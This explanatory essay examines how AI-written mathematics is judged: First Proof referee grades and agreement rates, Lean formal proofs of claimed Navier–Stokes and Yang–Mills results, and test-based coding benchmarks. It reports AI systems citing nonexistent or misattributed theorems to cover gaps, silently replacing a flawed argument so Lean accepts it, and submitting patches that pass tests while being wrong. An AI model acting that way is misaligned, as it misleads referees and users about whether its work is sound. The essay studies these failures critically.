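For the June round, the organisers appointed referees. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran four systems themselves, gave each 24 hours, and allowed no human input after the start. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by itself. The other three were harnesses: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, Moonshot from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. One of ProofCouncil's answers was lost to a technical failure, which left 39 solutions to grade.

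Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days. Two or three of them read each solution, which carried an animal name in place of the system's. They could ask each other to clarify mathematical points but had to make their own judgements, and gave one of four grades:

- *Essentially flawless*: any objections are about style.
- *Minor revisions*: there are a few errors, and they are easy to correct.
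- *Major revisions*: the strategy has a flaw in its execution that would take significant work to repair.
- *Reject*: the strategy isn't clearly salvageable.

The top two grades counted as a pass. Some referees asked where the boundaries between grades lay, so the editors gave them a test for solutions with a mathematical error or gap. A solution needed minor revisions if the referee was so confident that a mathematician in the area could fix the problem that nobody would need to review the correction. Otherwise, it needed major revisions.

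This test grades an error by whether it needs further checking, rather than by its size. A referee can call half a page of missing argument minor if any specialist would fill it in correctly, and can call a single unsupported line major if nobody is sure it is true. The grade may also depend on the referee, because one who happens to know the missing argument will be more confident that others can supply it.

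The editors also told referees to grade any comprehensible, correct solution "minor revisions" or better, however bad its writing or citations. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 2, which adapts a recent theorem by Richard Schwartz about paper Möbius bands, passed under this rule. The answer followed Schwartz's paper line by line in places, reusing his terminology and even his labels, without citing it. The editors thought a journal would probably have rejected it immediately if a human had submitted it. A pass in June therefore meant that the mathematics was correct or easy to correct, but a journal might still have rejected the paper.

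Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil had six passes, Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had five each, and Momus had one. The Momus team reported that faults corrupted at least four of Momus's calls to the model, so the score may understate what Momus can do. ProofCouncil's best result was on problem 5, about a heat equation with random disturbances. All three referees found its proof essentially flawless, and part of it proved a stronger result than the human solution did. No system made substantial progress on problem 4, which was in metric geometry.

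### A missing fact and a false lemma

Problem 8 concerned matroids, which are abstract structures that generalise linear independence. The task was to determine whether a symmetry that turns one ordered structure upside down extends to a larger structure. ProofCouncil correctly answered that it does, but the decisive step of its proof relied on a fact for which it cited two sources. The referees found that one source proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. They believed the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a way to prove it, but concluded that a proof would take substantial work.

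*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists every referee's recommendation in the June round. For this solution, two referees recommended major revisions and one recommended rejection. They seem to have agreed about what was missing and how hard it would be to supply. The wording of the grades allowed both recommendations, because the same solution can be read as a sound strategy with a large gap or as a strategy that nobody has shown to work. The editors sided with the minority and rejected the solution, which would have failed under either recommendation.

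The referees disagreed about whether a solution should pass only in the case of Moonshot's solution to problem 7. The problem asked whether a certain geometric complex can always shrink continuously to a point, and Moonshot found a valid counterexample. But its solution was far too long and relied on the word "admissible" without defining it. The referees had to guess what the word meant, and under their reading the mathematics was correct. They agreed that the text fell short of publication standards. Two still recommended minor revisions, as the editors' rule required for correct work, while the third recommended major revisions. The editors passed it, but they could have failed it on the same reports if they had given more weight to exposition.

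Moonshot's solution to problem 3 had a worse defect. The problem concerns a company whose shareholders own different fractions of it and each independently vote yes with probability *p*. It asks for which values of *p* the yes votes have at least a probability *p* of reaching a fraction *p* of the shares, however the shares are divided. For example, *p* = 60% fails because if two people each own half the company, the yes votes reach 60% only when both vote yes, which happens 36% of the time.

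The mathematicians who contributed the problem suspect that the inequality holds for every *p* up to one third. They had a proof only for values up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and thought that proving the full range might be as hard as proving a conjecture that has gone almost 40 years without a complete proof. Moonshot offered a proof of the full range. It dealt correctly with the values above one third, then based the rest on two lemmas that it attributed to published work. All three referees recommended rejection. They could find neither lemma in the cited sources, and they constructed an explicit counterexample to one of them.

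ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used a similar pair of unsupported lemmas on the same problem, and its referees noted that one lemma was slightly stronger than a form of an open conjecture. ProofCouncil proved the inequality only for particular fractions, some of them apparently new, and showed where it fails. Nobody had fully answered the question, and all three of ProofCouncil's referees were willing to pass a partial answer. They recommended minor revisions, mainly because of missing references and a missed connection to the older conjecture.

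### One hundred recommendations

We can calculate how often the June referees agreed from the list by Jiang and colleagues. Several of its authors had worked on Moonshot, but the recommendations come from First Proof's published record. There are 100 recommendations, since 22 solutions had three referees and 17 had two.

| Measure of agreement | On the four grades | On pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
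| Solutions on which every referee agreed | 30 of 39 (77%) | 38 of 39 (97%) |
| Pairs of referees who agreed | 68 of 83 (82%) | 81 of 83 (98%) |
| Pairs expected to agree by chance | 32% | 51% |

The chance figures show how often two referees would agree if they assigned grades at random in the same overall proportions. The real referees agreed far more often. The editors' summaries describe the referees as unanimous on two solutions to problem 1 for which the list shows a split. Counting those two as unanimous raises the number of solutions whose grade the referees agreed on from 30 to 32.

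These rates partly reflect how bad many of the solutions were. Referees unanimously rejected 17 of them, some of which were easy to judge. Four were explicitly presented as incomplete, and others were attempted proofs of false statements. Referees agreed on the grade for 20 of the 22 failing solutions but only 10 of the 17 passing ones. Disagreements over passing solutions were mostly between referees who saw no flaws and referees who wanted minor revisions.

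The minor revisions grade also hides a more basic disagreement. The referees nearly always agreed that a proof was good enough, but they often disagreed about whether its mathematics needed correcting. First Proof recorded whether a referee wanted better citations or had found a mathematical error or gap. Among the 17 passing solutions, the referees agreed that eight had no error or gap and that one did. On the other eight, at least one referee reported a mathematical problem and at least one other didn't.

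Some of these reported problems may not have been real. One referee flagged a step in Moonshot's solution to problem 2 as unclear, but the step follows immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. Others may have been real gaps that another referee missed, and we can't distinguish the two cases from the grades alone.

High agreement also doesn't show that the verdicts were correct. The referees worked in the same place for two days and could discuss the mathematics, so their judgements weren't fully independent. Some rejections have very strong evidence behind them, because anyone can verify a counterexample to a lemma. A verdict of "essentially flawless" means only that two or three experts looked for an error and found none. One referee who gave that verdict on a Moonshot proof warned that the proof was quite difficult to check line by line. First Proof has no independent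 record of which proofs are correct, so we can't calculate the referees' false acceptance rate from its data.

### Detail in the wrong places

The June referees repeatedly noticed that AI-written solutions tended to treat the routine parts of an argument meticulously and pass quickly over the hardest step. Abouzaid and colleagues describe a ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solution to problem 8 that was clearly written but spent a long time on easy material. The step that needed a substantial argument got one vague paragraph, which appealed to standard arguments and cited important works unrelated to the claim.

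Correct routine algebra in an AI-written proof is misleading because readers tend to take care over small matters as evidence of care over large ones. A human author who verifies every trivial identity has usually worried about the main lemma too. An AI system can easily produce pages of correct algebra, so the algebra is almost no evidence of whether the main lemma is true. Checking it also uses up the referee's attention before the step that matters.

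Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *RMA*, call this failing by omission, because the proof reads as finished although a required part is still open. Their system, Research Math Agents, therefore keeps a list of unresolved gaps and ranks each by its effect on the conclusion. A missing reference for a side remark gets a low priority, but if the central claim depends on the missing reference, the system does not treat the proof as complete. The system also checks whether its interpretation makes the problem trivial. A proof can be correct and still answer an easier question, as happened in June, when Moonshot proved a weaker theorem than problem 4 required.

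False citations can hide a gap in a proof particularly well. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem. A reader who trusted the citation would have found the rest of the argument valid, since it followed trivially from the quoted theorem. On problem 10, Momus invented a definition and cited a paper that predated the concept.

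ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made a subtler mistake on problem 5. It cited a result that holds for almost every starting point as if it held for every one. In mathematics, "almost every" allows a set of exceptions so small that it has measure zero, but ruling out those exceptions was the central difficulty of the problem. The editors thought that a non-expert would struggle to isolate the error. To catch it, a referee has to know the theorem already, or find it in the source and compare its exact conditions with how the proof uses it. Checking a citation this way takes time, and a long proof may have dozens.

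Scientific American describes the same overstatement of known results in the February submissions, along with crucial mistakes deep inside tedious calculations. Litt says that students aren't trying to make their errors, whereas the models "are not very honest". This suggests that the models intend to deceive, which the proofs alone can't establish. Training that rewards convincing answers could produce the same errors without any such intention, and they would be just as hard for a referee to find.

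How clearly a proof is written is not a reliable guide to whether it is correct. Referees found Moonshot's solution to problem 6 correct and complete, though one of them compared its style to a stream of consciousness. The ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solution to problem 8 was easy to read but lacked the main step of the proof.

### Negative marks

In the October round of First Proof, reported in *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), about 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. They no longer had to give the same grade to a correct but plagiarised proof and a well-cited proof with a small gap. According to Jiang and colleagues, the correctness score ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. A missing answer scored zero.

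Five systems took part, including Anthropic's Siege, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5; MerLean, an academic harness; and Humanize, which used Kimi K3, a model anyone can download.

| System | Main base model | Correct solutions out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra by itself | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
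| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Each problem was solved by at least one system. First Proof (2026) reports that the ProofCouncil harness got two more correct answers than GPT-6 Astra but cost about 52 times as much to run ($1,888 against $36). In June they had cost roughly $3,200 and $117. Humanize cost about $2,000, and all of its submissions contained major errors. MerLean solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did by itself, so a harness doesn't necessarily improve on its base model.

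First Proof says that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in June. But ProofCouncil's recorded total in June was six, so its gain was three unless First Proof counts the answer that the technical failure prevented toward its June total. The two rounds' scores may also not be comparable, because both the scoring and the problems changed.

The organisers introduced negative marks to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. If a sound proof earns 1 and a worthless one −1, submitting raises the expected score only when the proof is more likely than not to be sound. Siege declined to answer five problems, and three of the five proofs it submitted were correct (60%). If it had also submitted wrong proofs for the other five, only 30% would have been correct, and the referees would have had five more proofs to read. Siege's submissions were still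 no more reliable than those of GPT-6 Astra, which answered every problem and got 70% right, though the difference between the two systems means little with so few proofs.

The number of solutions that pass also depends on what the standard requires besides correctness. Referees judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. If a solution had to be both correct and adequately cited, Astra's score would fall from seven to at most four and ProofCouncil's from nine to at most seven. First Proof nonetheless found that the leading systems cited the literature substantially better than before. Even ProofCouncil, the best system, received negative average scores for exposition on a third of its solutions.

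When scores are averaged, a single referee who is convinced that a proof is wrong can block it. If two referees think a proof is flawless and give it the full score of 1, but a third gives it −1, the average is 0.33 and the proof doesn't count as correct. This may be sensible, because a referee who finds a real error is right however many others missed it. But it also lets one mistaken referee block a good proof. In June, the editors could instead read the reports and decide whose argument was better.

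### Eight out of ten

Other researchers have run First Proof's problems on their own systems. Zhao and colleagues report that human experts judged eight of ten solutions from their system, Research Math Agents, correct on the February problems, and eight of ten on the June problems. Eight is two more than any system passed in June, and it matches Litt's rough count for all the February models combined. Research Math Agents may be better than the earlier systems, but different experts might also have applied a different standard. Zhao and colleagues caution that differences in computing budgets, base models and evaluation methods affect comparisons with other systems. Jiang and colleagues report that their harness passed all ten June problems, but a language model graded those solutions, not First Proof's referees.

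*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026) describes an attempt on the February problems by Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent. Human experts graded the final solutions without altering them. First Proof had set no standard, so the team chose to count a solution as correct if it was "publishable after minor revisions". This resembles the pass mark that First Proof adopted in June but may be stricter, because ProofCouncil's uncredited adaptation of Schwartz's paper passed in June, and no journal would have published it in that form.

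Any expert-graded score depends on how good a solution must be to pass and how disagreements between experts are handled. In June, the pass mark mattered much more than the treatment of split verdicts. The editors' verdicts produced 17 passes. If only essentially flawless work had passed, there would have been five, and ProofCouncil's score would have dropped from six to two. If major revisions had also counted as a pass, there would have been 20. Requiring every referee to agree on a pass would have removed only one of the 17, Moonshot's solution to problem 7. This difference might not hold in another round, especially if more solutions fall close to the pass mark.

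A system's score can also depend on which of its solutions the experts grade. The Aletheia team ran two agents and designated one preferred solution for each problem, and it acknowledges that it drew on its own expertise to choose. The team warns in its paper that using human experts to select the best of many attempts could give a system a huge advantage. First Proof avoided this in June and October by running the systems itself and accepting only one solution to each problem.

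## Does a computer-checked proof remove the need for expert judgement?

A *formal proof* uses a language in which a program can check every step, so it offers stronger assurance than a referee's verdict. AI companies now publish formal proofs alongside their biggest mathematical claims. Mathematicians wanted such proofs long before then, partly because of what happened with the Kepler conjecture.

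### Twelve referees and a stack of oranges

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than a greengrocer's stack of oranges, which fills about 74% of it. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who spent about four years on it. They said they were 99% certain that the proof was correct, but they couldn't certify all the computer calculations and had no energy left to continue. The journal still published the main part in 2005.

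Hales had meanwhile started a project to write a formal proof, which he and about twenty colleagues finished in 2014. It showed that Kepler was right. But the programs checked a version of the argument that Hales had reworked for the purpose, so the formal proof didn't show that the manuscript the referees had read was free of errors.

Somebody still had to confirm that the formal statement was Kepler's conjecture, but the statement is short enough for a mathematician to do this in a few minutes. It applies to any set of points at least 2 apart, so that spheres of radius 1 around them don't overlap. It states that the number of these points within distance *r* of the origin is at most π*r*³/√18 plus some constant times *r*². The *r*² term allows for effects at the edge, which become negligible as *r* grows.

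### What Lean certifies

Lean, the proof checker that most AI companies use, works on the same principle. A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof. A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from earlier results or from the axioms, which are the starting assumptions. If the kernel accepts the file, the formal statement follows from the axioms. An author can cheat by adding an axiom or by using the keyword "sorry", which skips a step, but Lean can list both. On the narrow question of whether the formal statement follows from the axioms, Lean's false acceptance rate is about as close to zero as any checker's.

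Lean's acceptance of a proof does not settle whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians intended, whether an accompanying written proof is the one Lean checked, or whether anyone understands either proof.

The difficulty of the first question depends on the definitions, not on the length of the proof. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) mentions that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes 13 million lines. Nobody has to read them to know what the code proves, because the theorem fits on one line and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. A statement about modern geometry may depend on hundreds of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can turn it into a statement about something else.

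Such mistakes seem to have been common in a project that Meta announced in the spring of 2026. Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the results. In one book, Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalised, but a user couldn't find a single one without a fatal error. Another reported that in algebraic geometry, the system had managed only the results already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. These are forum comments about individual books, not an audit of all 26, but they show that a large body of code can compile while experts reject its content.

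### Navier–Stokes in 105 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about ninety years mathematicians had asked whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without bound in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to produce and verify a Lean version. OpenAI said it didn't intend to claim the prize.

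The official problem can be solved by proving any one of four statements, A to D. Under A and B, smooth solutions always exist, and under C and D, they can break down. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. In its proof, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth external force drives it to a singularity while its energy stays finite. The problem allows an external force in C and D but not in A and B, so the result doesn't tell us whether solutions can break down without one. A reader has to know the problem to notice this limit, which Lean's acceptance of the proof doesn't reveal.

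The Lean code persuaded mathematicians quickly. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported two weeks later that few of them thought the 166-page written proof was wrong. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the code compiled as expected and the community seemed to have reached a consensus on that basis. The Kepler referees had worked for four years without reaching one. But Lean had checked a translation of the written proof, also produced by an AI system, rather than the 166 pages themselves.

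### A wrong proof translated into a right one

*Autoformalisation* is translation by an AI system of ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language. Bastounis and colleagues show with a school-level example how it can hide an error. The claim is that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. This is true, but they supplied a wrong proof of it. The proof takes −1 as a double root and 1 as a single root, which gives *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². It then concludes that *p*(*x*) can't be negative because neither factor is.

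Both steps are wrong. The factorisation is false because the product equals −1 at *x* = 0, whereas *p*(0) = 1. Even if the factorisation were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is below 1.

They asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model returned a proof that corrected the swapped roots, using *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The square is never negative, and neither is *x* + 1 when *x* is at least −1, so the claim follows, and Lean accepted the proof. Anyone who saw only the original argument and the result from Lean would think that Lean had accepted the original argument.

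The model was working normally. An AI system that must produce code that compiles will revise it until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks only whether the code proves the statement. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by abandoning it. The system may also abandon a correct argument. In a second example, the model replaced a sound proof about symmetric matrices with a more direct one that skips a change of coordinates.

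One remedy is to have an AI system translate the Lean proof back into English and compare the result with the original text. Bastounis and colleagues argue that someone would then have to check both the back-translation and the comparison. Both checks are needed to show that the original text is correct. But authors who only want a readable proof that matches the code could publish the back-translation instead of the original, which would leave one translation to check.

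### Four derivatives or five

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code. Their clearest example is Lemma 8.6, which concerns functions on a torus, a square with its opposite edges joined. Given a smooth function *F* that averages to zero, the task is to find the function whose rate of change in one fixed direction is *F*. They write this solution as *N*⁻¹*F*. It can be rougher than *F*, so the proof needs to bound its derivatives using those of *F*:

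Paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C*ₘ ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K*ₘ ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖*G*‖ᵣ is the largest absolute value that *G* or any of its derivatives up to order *r* reaches, and *C*ₘ and *K*ₘ are constants that don't depend on *F*. To control *m* derivatives of the solution, the paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs *m* + 5.

The extra derivative comes from a difference in method. Both proofs split *F* into waves, each with a frequency *k*. Solving the equation can amplify a wave by a factor of about |*k*|, and each extra derivative of *F* offsets one such factor. In the paper, one of the four extra derivatives offsets the amplification, and the other three leave contributions that shrink like 1/|*k*|³. The frequencies form a two-dimensional grid, and the sum of these contributions over such a grid is finite whenever the exponent is above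 2, so four derivatives are enough. The Lean proof also uses one derivative to offset the amplification, but then applies a general result that uses four more, which makes five.

On this reasoning, the paper's estimate looks correct and the Lean version just uses one more derivative than it needs. The difference may also be harmless, because a smooth function has a fifth derivative too, and the extra one matters only if a later step depends on the exact count. But it takes a mathematician to work this out. Lean's acceptance is not evidence for the four-derivative bound, because the code that Bastounis and colleagues examined proves a different bound.

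A second mismatch is in the part of the proof showing that two solutions must be the same. The paper bounds the effect of pressure using only the local size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and neither bound can easily replace the other. The paper relies on a published theorem here that the Lean proof doesn't use, so the code would have compiled even if the paper had misapplied the theorem. This is a realistic worry, because First Proof's referees often found that AI systems had misused citations.

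The researchers told GPT-6 Astra Ultra where they suspected a mistranslation, and each time it described the discrepancy in a little over three minutes. They say that checking its answers against both texts was delicate and very time-consuming. They present just these two examples from the Navier–Stokes proof and don't suggest they are the only ones.

They also explicitly make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem and just differs from the paper. OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. That's plausible, but it would mean that Lean hasn't checked the written one.

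The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. It does matter to a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in other work, who can either rely on the Lean version, with its extra derivative, or check the paper's version by hand.

### What the impossibility theorem shows

Bastounis and colleagues also make a much broader claim, that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem", but the theorem supporting it is narrower than this wording suggests.

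They imagine a textbook that lists every polynomial with whole-number coefficients in a variable *n* and *k* other variables, where *k* is at least nine. The author picks one of these polynomials and defines *N* as the smallest natural number *n* for which no natural-number values of the other variables make the polynomial zero. The author then sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. If *N* exists, the remark is trivially true. But if such values exist for every *n*, then *N* doesn't exist, and the remark isn't about anything.

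The theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial on the list, whether *N* exists, even if it has access to a perfect solver for the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. "Harder than any computational problem" means precisely that more complicated definitions of the same kind raise the difficulty without limit.

A conclusion about translation requires further assumptions about what a trustworthy translator must do. We assume that it must always either translate the text faithfully or report that the text can't be translated, and that it must refuse any text that defines a number that doesn't exist. No algorithm can do this for every possible text. The theorem doesn't rule out a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know". Arguably, it also doesn't rule out one that adds "if such an *N* exists" to the formal statement, as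 a careful human might.

The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a faithful translation of any particular paper, or an expert check of that translation. It also doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches, which arose because the two proofs used different methods. Bastounis and colleagues say they will publish work on how to design trustworthy translators.

More usefully, their example shows that somebody has to know Lean's conventions to notice some mistakes in a translation. For the simple polynomial *x* + *y* − *n*, *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 is always a solution, so *N* doesn't exist. But Lean's function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function silently sets *N* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean accepts the remark even though *N* was never defined.

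### "The paper is not written for humans"

Most mathematicians who commented on the Navier–Stokes proof accepted the result but complained that they had learned little from it. James Maynard, a Fields Medalist at Oxford, told NPR that extracting any human understanding from the proof had been very difficult. Gómez-Serrano said that the paper wasn't written for humans and didn't explain which parts were important and which were routine. He thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting.

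Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called it "a terribly written paper". He had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and was in a dispute with OpenAI over how its project began, so he isn't a neutral critic. But his complaint matches those of the others, and he made a similar one about his own rushed, AI-assisted preprints.

Understanding matters partly because, as Buckmaster told NPR, deeper insight into Navier–Stokes would probably give researchers new tools for studying complicated flows, which could in turn improve models of turbulence and lift. A certificate that a singularity exists doesn't supply those tools. Three days after the announcement, 25 Fields Medalists published a letter that made the general case. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports that they described solving problems as only a proxy for the real goal of conceptual understanding.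 They also objected that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work.

Knowing that a statement is true is still useful without an explanation, because it tells researchers which direction to work in. Bastounis and colleagues grant that mathematicians want to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, even though much of what interests them is the ideas a proof might contain. Human mathematicians also write proofs that hardly anyone can follow, but AI proofs arrive faster and may have no author who can explain them.

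Some people have begun working on the explanations. OpenAI set up an independent mathematics advisory group on 21 September to help review and disseminate its results. After a Royal Society meeting at the end of October, Hindustan Times reported that mathematicians were still trying to follow the Navier–Stokes argument. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, said at the meeting that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

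Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that students at Caltech planned a "Mathathon" in which a hundred teams would attack open problems with AI. After thousands of people signed a letter of protest, the students decided that teams would instead look for new proofs of old results whose existing proofs are long and hard to understand. One candidate is the Feit–Thompson theorem about finite groups, whose original proof fills the entire Fall 1963 issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*. A team led by Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the theorem in 2012. Nobody doubts the theorem, but mathematicians would still like a proof they can follow.

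### 722 manuscripts on 372 problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large batch of AI-written mathematics. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the release contains 722 papers on 372 open problems. News reports of 722 manuscripts and of more than 300 results are both right, because they count different things. Some papers rely on results from others. For example, a 62-page proof about which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new papers in the release, neither of which anyone had confirmed.

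| | Share or number |
|---|---|
| Problems OpenAI claims to have fully solved | 63% of 372, or about 234 |
| Problems solved only in special cases | 27% of 372, or about 100 |
| Results with a complete Lean certificate | 42% |
| Proofs withdrawn within four days | 3 |
| Other proofs that needed repairs | 14 |

If the 42% refers to problems, at least a third of the claimed full solutions have no complete certificate, so readers have only the written proof. The withdrawals and repairs cover 17 proofs, or about 2% of the manuscripts. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in frontier mathematics. But four days is very little time for experts to read 722 papers, so 2% is only a minimum for the true error rate.

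The number of failed attempts also matters. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and released results on roughly 9% of them. The share of uncertified results that are right depends heavily on how OpenAI separated good attempts from bad ones. For example, if the model made one attempt per problem, and OpenAI's filter kept every good attempt but also let through 2% of the bad ones, about 74 of the 372 results would be wrong. Certificates rule out this kind of error if the formal statements are right.

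Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formalised statements matched the original problems. They were comfortable with at least one, which concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The claimed result in the model's 199-page paper is that none has a real part above 7/8, whereas previous results had excluded only a narrowing region near real part 1. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a mistake. An expert can check it even if they could never get through the full paper.

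### The Yang–Mills proof

Checking the statement is much harder when the definitions are in dispute. Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four known fundamental forces. Physicists use it with great success, but nobody had shown that it exists in a mathematically rigorous form. To solve the Millennium Prize problem, someone must prove that it does and that it has a *mass gap*, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

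On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved existence, but it did not claim the mass gap. The company's statement, which the mathematical physicist Peter Woit (2026) quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, dates the written proof to 9 September and the Lean version to 16 October. OpenAI gave the material to five outside physicists and let them decide when to publish, although its mathematics advisory group called for immediate release. For two weeks other outsiders had neither the 1,147-page proof nor the code, so they could not check the Lean certificate.

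On 10 November the committee said that it was satisfied and published the code, which runs to about a million lines. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the physicists had checked that the formal statement corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. They were vouching for the theorem because Lean had accepted the proof and they had read the statement themselves. That's a reasonable division of labour, but it depends on the physicists having read the statement correctly.

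In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit disputes the reading, pointing out that the official problem text, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes "weak existence" as a solution unless the proof also establishes properties of the resulting theory. A weak existence proof builds a series of approximations and shows that they have at least one limit, but not that there is only one or what properties it has. Woit says OpenAI's proof is of this kind and calls the company's claim extremely misleading. According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the paper that accompanies the code acknowledges that it proves neither a unique limit nor a mass gap.

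Lean can't settle this, because the disagreement is about whether the theorem is the one the prize problem asks for. On the wording Woit quotes, he seems to be right unless the formal result establishes enough about the limit, which only a specialist can judge. There are specialists on the other side, including Jaffe, who sat on the committee, and Witten, who told Mint that the proof was a "very important milestone", though he doubted that it would change how physicists work.

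An independent attempt to write the prize problems in Lean shows how easily a formal statement about Yang–Mills theory can go wrong. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* warns that its existence statement for Yang–Mills isn't properly tied to the theory, so a two-dimensional toy model could satisfy it. Until September 2026, one of its requirements was also contradictory. Because no theory could meet the definition, Lean would have accepted a proof of any claim about every theory that did.

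In late November the committee responded to criticism by releasing the 1,147 pages, together with material on two related theories. By then other groups had used AI agents to write their own explanations from the published code, starting within hours of the code's release. Woit remains unconvinced. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* he describes the committee's assessments of the Yang–Mills material as mainly checks that the Lean code matches the written claims, and its assessments of the other two theories as highly incomplete.

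## Why do programs that pass their tests still fail review?

Lean can check every step of a proof because somebody has written down exactly what the proof must establish. Most software has no such statement, so developers rely on tests. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody thought to test, or it can work perfectly but be too messy to maintain.

Benchmarks for AI coding use such tests to check the AI's work. The best known is SWE-bench, whose problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts with an *issue* (a report of a bug or a missing feature) that a developer has since resolved. The AI model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a *patch* (a set of changes to the code).

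OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests, all of which a model's patch must pass. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the patch has resolved the issue. Tests in the second set pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model sees neither set. The tests come from the project's own history, so they usually check for the particular fix that a human developer chose.

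### Splitting a £10 bill

Suppose a program splits restaurant bills in whole pence. A user reports that when three people split £10.00, each pays £3.33, which leaves the bill a penny short. The developer's fix charges the spare penny to the first person, and a new test checks that the shares are 334, 333 and 333 pence. An older test checks that £9.00 splits into three shares of £3.00. Three AI models then try to fix the same problem.

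| Patch | Is it correct? | Does it pass both tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds one penny to the first share if the bill doesn't divide evenly | No, £11.00 between three comes to £10.99 | Yes |
| Gives any spare pennies to the last people | Yes | No, its shares are 333, 333 and 334 |
| Gives any spare pennies to the first people, using rounding code copied from elsewhere in the project | Yes | Yes |

The first patch passes the tests although it is wrong, and the second fails them although the issue didn't specify who should pay the extra penny. A better test would try many bills and check only that the shares add up to the total and differ by at most a penny, so the first patch would fail and the second would pass.

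No such test would catch the problem with the third patch, which is that it copies the existing rounding code. A reviewer would probably ask its author to call that code instead, so that anyone who changes the rounding later doesn't have to remember to change it in two places. Security flaws can also get past ordinary tests. If the program looks up past bills by pasting a customer's name into a database command, it will return the right bills for every name in the tests, but an attacker who types a command in place of a name may be able to read everyone's bills.

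### 138 problems that o3 kept failing

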